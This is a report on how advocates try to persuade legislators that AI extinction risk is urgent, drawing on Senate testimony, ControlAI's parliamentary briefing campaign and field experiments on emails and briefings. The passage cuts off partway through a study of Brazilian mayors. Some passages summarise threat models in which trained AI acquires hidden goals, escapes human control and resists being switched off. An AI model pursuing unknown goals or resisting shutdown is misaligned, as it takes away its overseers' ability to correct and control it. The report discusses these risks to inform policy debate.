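# Persuading decision-makers that AI risk is urgent: barriers, methods and evidence

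## Who has to be convinced, and of what

People have tried for decades to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, but few of these attempts reached national legislatures before 2023. The advocates are mostly AI researchers, heads of AI companies and staff of small nonprofits. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps one that kills everyone, and that governments have to start preparing before anyone can be sure. Their audience is decision-makers, the people who control public money, grants, legislation or the political agenda, such as legislators, ministers, budget officials and foundation officers. Advocates often get neither funding nor legislation, partly because experts disagree about the danger and partly because anyone warning of something that has not happened yet faces similar difficulty. Political scientists were studying how officials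 treat such warnings long before they studied warnings about AI.

### What the warners claim

The warnings are mostly about systems that companies have not built yet. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence would be AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, which would also include an engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people.

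One route to disaster is misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this risk to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon take expertise that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that AI tools at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them.

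The other main route is loss of control, which takes longer to explain. In his written testimony for the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, started from the field's usual definition, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. For most of AI's history, engineers wrote those objectives in. Developers instead make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by running quintillions of small adjustments on billions or trillions of numbers until the output imitates human text. People write with goals, such as persuading, selling or winning office, so a system that imitates them may pick up goals too, and Russell says nobody has a way to find out which ones. If such a system became better than people at planning and persuasion, people might be unable to stop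 it from getting what it aimed at. The system would not have to be conscious for this to happen. Russell compares the human position to that of a chess player who loses to a more competent program.

Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and a critic of doomsday talk, adds structural disruption, a risk that arises without any AI system malfunctioning or being maliciously misused. Her example is an AI system good enough at locating a rival's retaliatory weapons to upset nuclear deterrence.

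People who warn about AI risk vary widely in how strongly they state it. Russell wrote of potential risks "up to and including human extinction". Malo Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since 2000, told senators that extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving the control problem. He granted in the same statement that the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential threat. The two claims are consistent, but they leave legislators without an existing example of the threat to examine.

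A claim about time turns worry about AI into a demand for action now. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made current AI possible, testified beside Amodei and Russell that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. The short end of that range, say five years, worried him because reducing the threats would take longer. The argument for acting early can hold even if a longer timeline is more likely. Suppose a country needs six years to pass a law, staff an agency and develop tests that work, but the arrival date becomes clear only a year or two beforehand. A government that waits for clarity will then be too late whether human-level AI arrives in seven years or in twenty. The argument does assume that early preparation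 is useful and doesn't cost too much, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

Other experts reject most or all of the warning. Martin Casado, a partner in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told senators in a written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data" and may frighten governments into rules that stifle useful innovation. Omaar compared the fear to the earlier one that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She conceded, though, that policymakers cannot know which group of experts is right and will have to contend with the possibility that the warning is correct.

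### Who decides

Legislators vote on laws and question witnesses in public, but few control what comes to a vote. Committee chairs choose which bills get a hearing, and in the US Senate the majority leader largely decides what reaches the floor. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2023, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, complained that after years of talk there had been "absolutely zero movement" towards floor votes on the big technology companies. He was already convinced that Congress should act, so convincing him further would have changed little.

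An outsider usually reaches a legislator through a staffer, who reads, filters and summarises what the legislator sees. Staffers cannot vote on bills, but they can stop a letter from going further.

Ministers and senior officials matter more in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where the government introduces most of the bills that become law. Officials draft those bills and run the agencies that apply them. In the United States, department heads can also make rules under existing laws without a new vote.

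Budget committees and finance ministries control funding. After a US law authorises a programme, the appropriations committees still have to fund it through a separate bill, normally every year. A foundation officer can fund research, or people who warn about AI risk, without a legislative vote, but cannot oblige a company to test a model.

One warning can contain requests for several people. Bourgon sent senators a list of requests that included a registry of advanced AI chips, a bigger budget for the Department of Commerce to stop chip smuggling, and an international alliance to confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters. A legislator could write a bill for the registry, but appropriators would have to find the money for Commerce, and a president and several foreign governments would have to form the alliance.

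### Four steps from a warning to a result

First, someone has to hear the warning, usually through an email, a phone call or a briefing (a meeting where an outsider explains an issue to a decision-maker or staffer). A useful briefing includes an ask, which is a specific request to the decision-maker, such as to sign a statement, back a bill or fund a programme.

The decision-maker then has to believe the warning, or at least enough of it to act. The frame matters here, meaning the aspect of the issue that a message puts first, such as national security, ethics or extinction. A senator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still believe Amodei about bioweapons and vote for testing, which Bourgon wants for other reasons. Decision-makers therefore don't always have to believe the strongest claim, and insisting on it may make them harder to persuade.

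Next, the person has to give the issue priority over others they also believe in. Salience is how much an issue weighs with voters or officials against other issues, as distinct from what they think of it. People often confuse the two. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would change their vote over it.

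Last comes the money or the law itself, with all the procedure that involves.

In an invented example, a researcher emails a senator's office to ask for $15 million a year for a government laboratory to test frontier models for dangerous biological knowledge. A staffer arranges a half-hour briefing. The senator reads the staffer's one-page memo, phones two biologists she trusts, and is convinced. She makes the programme one of her three budget requests for the year and lobbies colleagues for it in person. But the appropriations subcommittee that funds the laboratory has a fixed total, smaller than last year's, and its chair would have to cut a grant that pays for jobs in his own state to fit the programme in. He likes the idea but tells her to try again next year, and the laboratory gets none of the money.

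The researcher, who sees only the result, may well conclude that the senator was never persuaded and send her more evidence. But the senator needs a committee chair who has a reason to move money, and more papers on bioweapons won't give the chair one.

Studies of the process tend to cover one step at a time. Hearing and belief are the easiest steps to study with a field experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people in their normal setting to different treatments, such as two versions of an email to legislators' offices, and compare what they do. Researchers cannot randomly assign a budget crisis or a disaster. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and official attention to a problem, and it can push an issue up the agenda in a week. A false alarm, which is a warning of an event that does not happen in the stated time, may push the issue down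 the agenda and make decision-makers less willing to hear the next person who warns them.

### How the warnings became public

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, was the first of them to reach a mass audience. The institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures within a week, and the count later passed 31,000. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute had to explain that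 it was not proposing to halt all AI research. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed it that day, according to Fortune (2023). They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that they kept it short because experts found the most severe risks difficult to talk about, and a short text would let each see how many others shared the concern. The statement was a clever way to get a hearing and some credibility,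 but it included no specific request, so a legislator who agreed with all of it still had nothing to vote for.

The Senate held hearings during the same period. At the first, on 16 May (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it "can go quite wrong". He shares the blame for the discussion moving from extinction to jobs. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that same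 morning that the Senate's founders had meant it to "slow things down".

Ten weeks later Blumenthal was himself talking about "potentially even human extinction" and about AI that resists being switched off. He wanted a new agency that would write rules and fund research into countermeasures. By then the extinction statement had come out, he had read the witnesses' testimony, and people at home in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was scary, but there is no way to tell which of these moved him. Hawley's priorities at that hearing were workers, children, consumers and national security. The bill that he and Blumenthal had introduced by then would have let people sue AI companies. The witnesses' requests also differed widely in scale. Amodei wanted funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, which would take one line in a budget. Bengio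 wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable, and no committee controls spending on that scale.

One morning in December, Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's agenda as majority leader, held a closed-format forum on "doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, lists Bengio, Russell and Bourgon among the speakers, along with Casado and Omaar. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter, said that the goal was "not to cause panic", and asked for specific policies and fewer analogies with fire and nuclear power. He had not yet decided whether the warnings were right, and asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed.

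The demands grew after that. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The warnings of 2026 were much stronger, and some came from inside the companies. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm among legislators that September after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. Pentagon officials dismissed such talk, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems, but would have to reintroduce it when the new Congress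 begins in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

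## Getting a hearing: emails, briefings and requests

Sanders could warn of an emergency from the Senate floor, but an outsider with the same worry usually has to start by emailing an office where nobody knows them. If a staffer thinks the issue merits a briefing and the legislator agrees to the request, the legislator then acts publicly, such as by signing a statement or proposing a change to a bill.

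Most attempts to persuade decision-makers get no further than an email. Researchers have run experiments on this stage, including a large one with emails about AI. The evidence on meetings about AI comes mostly from advocates' accounts of their own work.

### Who reads the email

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that hardly anyone in UK parliamentarians' offices could spend much time researching AI, though most of the staffers she spoke to wanted to learn more. She briefed the parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. An MP typically had three to five staffers,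 many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures had two to four, and some peers had none.

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their experience was mostly occasional use of ChatGPT or a similar tool for small tasks, such as help with a speech. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The figure is rough because she wasn't running a survey and met only people who had agreed to see her. It also dates from early 2025, and AI has been in the news far more since then.

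Congressional offices in Washington have more ranks. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a conversation between LessWrong forum users Orpheus and hath, lists them from the top: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, then interns and fellows. Orpheus, who met dozens of staffers in 2023, mostly saw assistants and correspondents. Meeting junior staff can be enough, because some members of Congress will trust even an intern to lead on a subject the intern knows well. Orpheus says the staffers knew AI was important but, with about a hundred priorities each, had not had time to read about it.

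A staffer that busy leaves most emails unanswered but may still welcome half an hour with someone who will explain what a large language model is. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff liked being able to ask "silly questions". But an office with no time for its own research depends heavily on whoever comes to brief it. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, describes US state legislators caught between industry lobbyists who tell them that regulation would be harmful and advocacy groups that warn of AI's dangers.

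### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to test what gets a response from US state legislative offices. They emailed more than 7,300 offices, nearly all of them. They registered their plan before running the study, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one framed around economic and technological competition and the other around social and ethical effects. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly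 arrested because of facial recognition.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Compared with the control group, offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more and offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because people in AI policy put so much weight on expertise. Emails framed around ethics drew as much engagement as those framed around competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

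Legislators engaged more in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Resources vary widely, as some state legislatures meet for a month a year while others have full-time staff. Advocates with a new issue may therefore find the most interest in well-staffed legislatures with little experience of it, but the legislatures that most need information often have nobody free to read it.

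These percentages are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. In a similar trial in 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 2022). For the first email, 18.7 percent opened it, 3.2 percent clicked on the link to a policy brief and 0.3 percent, or about 20 people, asked to consult a researcher. If 3 percent of offices click on a plain email about AI, a 34 percent increase would raise that to about 4 percent.

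Whether an office opens an email is also a poor guide to what it does next. Purtle and colleagues found that 22.8 percent of legislators opened an email with figures and costs for their own state, against 18.5 percent for a version with national figures. But the state version led to no more clicks on the brief or requests for consultation. Only Democrats opened the state version more often than the national one. Even that difference is uncertain, because Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in models that accounted for this grouping.

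Stories can also backfire. In email trials on substance use, described in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, legislators' offices clicked more on the fact sheet when senders told their own story or explained why they studied the problem. When senders told somebody else's story, offices opened and answered fewer emails. Yet stories about AI raised engagement even though Robert Williams's arrest was also somebody else's story, so it is hard to give a general rule. Pugel, Long and colleagues note in *Profiles of policymaker engagement with scientific communication* that there is little recent evidence on how legislators handle email.

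The AI experiment has bigger limits for people who warn of catastrophe. Schiff and Schiff ran it in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few state legislators had dealt with AI. An email on the subject may get more interest now, or it may go unnoticed among dozens like it. Neither frame was about extinction or loss of control. The emails also asked for very little. Clicking on the fact sheet takes a second and commits the legislator to nothing, and the click may come from a curious staffer or from someone who opposes all regulation of AI.

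### Fifty to seventy meetings in Washington

Orpheus got people to do much more than click a link, but did not run an experiment. In March 2023 Orpheus began working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety, which was about to answer a federal request for comments on AI accountability. Orpheus wondered how people in Congress would react to the ideas in that answer and consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The great majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged Orpheus to approach Congress, but one fairly prominent person advised against it, for fear that a clumsy advocate could do damage.

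Orpheus went in May and June, with the centre's approval, and sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. It had one or two bullet points about the centre and one about the response to the request for comments. Between 50 and 70 meetings followed. Orpheus doubts that an email on any other issue would have led to so many, because everyone in Congress wanted to know about AI that spring and few people were offering to explain it.

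At a typical meeting, Orpheus introduced the centre, said the topic was global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, and stopped for questions. Staffers asked about extinction and deepfakes, and about how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Orpheus had expected them to find talk of extinction far-fetched, but few did. Many seemed worried and were glad that someone else was working on the problem, but had no plans to work on it themselves.

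Orpheus points out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell anyone that a meeting was a waste of time. A pleasant conversation is therefore poor evidence of success, so Orpheus paid attention to what staffers did afterwards. Some sent drafts that their offices were working on, others introduced colleagues, and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress, two in all. About 10 percent of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central role in someone else's. Around four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help a bill along, and Orpheus thinks that most of the trip's value lay in finding them. For two months' work, four is a respectable number of people to phone when a bill comes up, though it is a small number if the aim was to convert staffers.

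Many staffers asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, but the centre had only a paper of more than 20 pages. Someone has to turn a paper like that into a bill before a legislator can introduce it, and staffers with many other priorities are unlikely to do that work. Orpheus would now bring a short draft bill, a one-page summary and business cards, and would write a much shorter paper.

Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of threats, and would give it more emphasis another time. In a later comment on the same page, Orpheus added that advocates no longer need to argue in meetings that AI matters for national security, because Washington accepts that. Orpheus advised them to explain particular threats clearly, bring specific requests for specific agencies, and show how a proposal serves American interests, because US officials will judge it by those interests.

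### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI built its British campaign around a single request. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, lgonza and a co-author describe the method as a funnel that runs from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament.

The outreach began in December 2024, when ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others cold. More of them accepted than she had expected. If people didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought a reply depended on her email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. The child maltreatment trial offers slight support for this approach. When Purtle and colleagues sent a second email two weeks after the first, 17.7 percent of legislators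 opened it, almost as many as had opened the first, though only 2.3 percent clicked. García Martínez also tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested, and she asked for an introduction if she had trouble reaching them.

Two people from ControlAI usually led each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. They showed the parliamentarian the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories early on, because signatories like Hinton and Bengio have an authority on the subject that a policy advisor lacks. Then they explained the technology from the beginning, without jargon, including why developers don't really understand how their own systems work inside. García Martínez compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show are safe before the public uses them. She brought press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and could cite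 a YouGov poll done with ControlAI in which 87 percent supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release.

She kept the pitch simple because parliamentarians who sign something have to be able to explain it to colleagues and constituents in their own words. They will avoid speaking about an argument they can't reconstruct. She advises keeping about 80 percent of a pitch the same between meetings and using the rest to try new material, preferably on staffers, who ask more questions and say frankly what they haven't understood.

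Some parliamentarians objected that company heads were hyping AI to attract investment. García Martínez thinks this is a fair concern, but points out that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Other parliamentarians were defeatist, asking how governments that couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet would manage something as powerful as AI. She replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act before then. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. Assumptions like this often stay unspoken, and an advocate who doesn't ask about them may spend the meeting answering an objection that nobody holds.

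The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it against an alternative. García Martínez noted when people took notes, when their attention drifted and whether they signed. She could tell from this that a meeting had gone well, but not whether it went well because the argument was good or because the listener was already sympathetic.

At first, people told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement. By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers it had met were publicly supporting the campaign. lgonza and a co-author report that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisors had done the work, holding more than 160 meetings.

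lgonza and the co-author put the conversion rate at about 48.5 percent, and Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, gives it as roughly one in two. It is tempting to set this beside the earlier one in three and conclude that the pitch got much better. But the two rates measure different things. The later one covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they came to the meeting, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. García Martínez gave a share of all the lawmakers ControlAI had met. The pitch may well have improved. It is also possible that some people from the early briefings signed months later, or that supporters introduced colleagues who thought as they did.

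Judging by the figures, many signatures did not come from a briefing. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5 percent would give about 78 signatures, leaving 47 that came about in other ways. That remainder could be smaller, because 160 is the minimum number of meetings.

The text they signed is milder than "125 lawmakers warn of extinction" would suggest. On extinction, the signatories only note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. They say in their own voice that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK can manage the risks by delivering on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Members of the governing party can sign more easily because the extinction warning is attributed to others and the government had already promised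 the regulation. The signatories still say much more about superintelligence than most politicians had in 2024.

Some signatories went further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee approved another debate for MPs. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, had drafted it with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to write a report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote. By then, from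 some 1,400 parliamentarians across the UK, the campaign had led to about 160 meetings, 125 signatures and one proposed amendment, but no law.

### Letters from constituents, and the campaigns abroad

ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for writing to their legislators. lgonza and a co-author say that its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and estimate that these alone brought in 5 to 10 signatories, or at least a thousand emails per signature. A briefing yields far more signatures per contact, but it takes up an advisor's time, while the emails take ControlAI very little effort once the tool exists.

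A low yield also fits the findings of a Canadian study of emails about climate change. *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* (2020) tested how 335 MPs responded to emails from constituents, using 18,776 tweets. MPs who had heard from constituents did not post more in favour of climate action overall, although there was some evidence of an effect in the governing Liberal Party. In an interview afterwards, one political staffer said that most messages on climate came automatically from websites, with no personal touch, according to an article in The Conversation. Tweets are only one possible response, and a full inbox could still make an MP think that an issue matters more to voters, even if extra copies of a form letter add no new arguments.

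The campaign has since spread with very few staff. Andrea reports that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. According to lgonza and a co-author, one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits its work with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where Andrea, Bourgon and Tegmark testified. A hearing is a larger result than a signature because it puts the warning on the public record and usually requires a committee's agreement. However, ControlAI's account is the only evidence here that its briefings led to the hearings.

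In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress in about nine months, along with staffers at more than 90 offices. Most of these meetings, like Orpheus's, were therefore with people who could only pass the message on. By June 2026 ControlAI counted more than 100 briefings of members and staff, and more than 195,000 messages from citizens to their elected officials. Its request, a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, is much bigger than the British one, and it doesn't report how many members have agreed to it. ControlAI turns down smaller measures, such as a moratorium on data centres, if they don't deal with extinction risk. The British success rate therefore can't be applied to Washington, where the person in the meeting usually has no vote and the request is harder to grant.

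### How much a signature is worth

lgonza and the co-author compared the British campaign with eight others to find out whether 125 signatures is a lot. They conclude that it ranks at or near the top for speed of recruitment, and that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from superintelligence. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. Their figures for the campaign also come from ControlAI. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but lgonza and the co-author also chose the comparison campaigns and decided how demanding each ask was, and those choices affect the ranking.

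The table uses their numbers. The last column is calculated by division and counts only MPs, because several of the campaigns did not recruit peers or members of devolved legislatures.

| Campaign and starting year | Who signed or joined | Time | What they agreed to | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | Statement on superintelligence and regulation | about 35 |
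| Zero Hour, 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | Referendum on the European Union | 87 |
| The Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | about 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | about 50 MPs | 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies | about 17 |
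| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Broad environmental principles | about 9 |
| Results UK, 1986 | more than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Membership of parliamentary groups | not separable |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Online pledge | none |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Voter pledge | none |

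ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about twice as fast as Zero Hour, which lgonza and the co-author consider its closest equivalent. Counting only MPs, the two recruited at the same rate, and the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast as either. The MP count is the better measure for anyone who wants a law, because the Commons can usually override the Lords, and peers face no voters and so risk less by signing. The last two campaigns in the table didn't recruit national legislators, so they are of little use for judging ControlAI's speed.

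The best argument for ControlAI is that its issue was new. MPs had been hearing about climate change and the European Union for years before the campaigns on those issues began, and 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge started. Before ControlAI began, lgonza and the co-author say, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Novelty is a handicap, but it can also help. Schiff and Schiff found more interest in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and a politician can sign more freely when the parties haven't taken sides.

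Self-selection is a problem for any conversion rate. ControlAI held about 160 meetings, so at least 1,200 of the UK's parliamentarians had no briefing, and some of them surely ignored the invitation because the subject seemed silly or unimportant. Those who accepted were probably already more curious or more worried. The rate of one in two therefore can't be applied to the rest, and it will probably fall as the campaign reaches less receptive parliamentarians.

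We also can't tell from the rate how many people the briefing persuaded. The campaign deserves credit for the signatures, since hardly any of the signatories would have signed a statement that nobody had shown them. But some may have already been worried about superintelligence and signed because someone asked, not because the briefing changed their minds. ControlAI could test this fairly easily. It could take the next 100 parliamentarians who accept a meeting and randomly choose 50 to have the briefing first. The other 50 would get the statement with a short covering note, and their briefing two months later. If 25 of the first group signed, and 20 of the second signed before their briefing, the briefing would have added little, and three advisors could spend more of their time on covering notes.

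The number of signatures also matters less than what they lead to. In the Big Ask campaign, the environmental group Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. lgonza and the co-author call signing a low-commitment act, but around 200,000 people had written to their MPs and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and it became law in November 2008. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak but only 49 after the 2024 election, because many of its members lost their seats. ControlAI's list is cross-party, which gives it some protection from such election losses. But its roughly 46 MPs make up only about 7 percent of the Commons, and ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, while AI companies have concentrated on ministers.

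## Whether evidence changes officials' beliefs and votes

ControlAI offered its briefing to everyone who accepted a meeting, so it has no comparison group. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which bills he explained to which members of an American state legislature. The briefings won support for the bills, though only from a few legislators at a time. Other researchers have run experiments with mayors, civil servants and aid officials. All of these experiments were about ordinary proposals, such as scholarships and tax letters, rather than AI, and in most cases the programme's effects had already been measured.

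### Briefings by lottery

Zelizer worked as an intern for a legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. The legislature, which he keeps anonymous, had part-time members and little staff. Over three weeks he briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, nearly all of them in person. For each legislator, he picked four of the study's 16 bills at random and explained only those, so he could compare how the same person treated bills with and without a briefing.

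Each bill came with a short research report. The report on scholarships for student officers covered the existing rule, the problem with it, the proposed change and the cost, which was more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills and did not discuss interest groups' views of them.

The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1 percent of those he had not. That is an increase of more than 60 percent in relative terms, but only about five extra cosponsorships for every hundred bills explained, with a margin of error from about one to ten. On these figures, three in five of the cosponsorships that followed a briefing would have happened anyway.

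One of the 16 bills had a drafting error serious enough to turn powerful lobbyists against it, and the briefings on that bill were critical. The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote. Even so, support was about 17 percentage points lower among legislators who got the briefing than among those who did not, 93 percent of whom voted for the bill. This is weak evidence, because only about 20 legislators had heard the criticism, so the difference comes to three or four votes, and Zelizer singled out the bill after the fact. If the pattern holds more widely, criticism of a bill can keep reducing support after the fault has been fixed. Advocates who bring a draft bill to a meeting, as Orpheus now recommends, would then have good reason to have a lawyer check it first.

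The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. At an average level of past agreement with the sponsor, briefed legislators had a 10.7 percent chance of cosponsoring, compared with 5.1 percent for the others. At low levels of agreement, the briefing made little difference. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), which covers the same experiment, Zelizer concludes that information polarised the legislators because it persuaded those who were inclined to agree and left the rest unconvinced. He is cautious about this finding because he could randomise only the briefings, not the legislators' sympathies.

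Zelizer combined this experiment with a repeat the following year and found that having an officemate who got the briefing had nearly 80 percent as much effect as getting it directly. This indirect effect appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for those that died in committee, so legislators may consult a colleague only when they have to vote. A trial that delayed AI briefings for half the parliamentarians would have to allow for this effect, because those still waiting might hear the argument from colleagues.

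Group discussion did better across party lines. A caucus of first-term members from both parties chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings, and those bills gained cosponsors and votes. The gains were largest among members who were not in the sponsor's party. Zelizer suggests that legislators normally view a bill less favorably when it comes from the other party, and that discussion removed most of this bias. Advocates usually ask for private meetings, but a briefing for members of both parties might reach people a private meeting would not.

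Legislators also change their votes when they learn what voters think. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents, although they had learned nothing about whether the spending would work.

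### What mayors did afterwards

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether evidence leads officials to run their towns differently, which takes more effort than adding a name to a bill. They studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a national convention in late 2016, and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session about reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38 percent of those invited came. In 45 minutes, a local presenter explained how much such letters had increased tax payments in earlier trials, took questions and handed out a summary.

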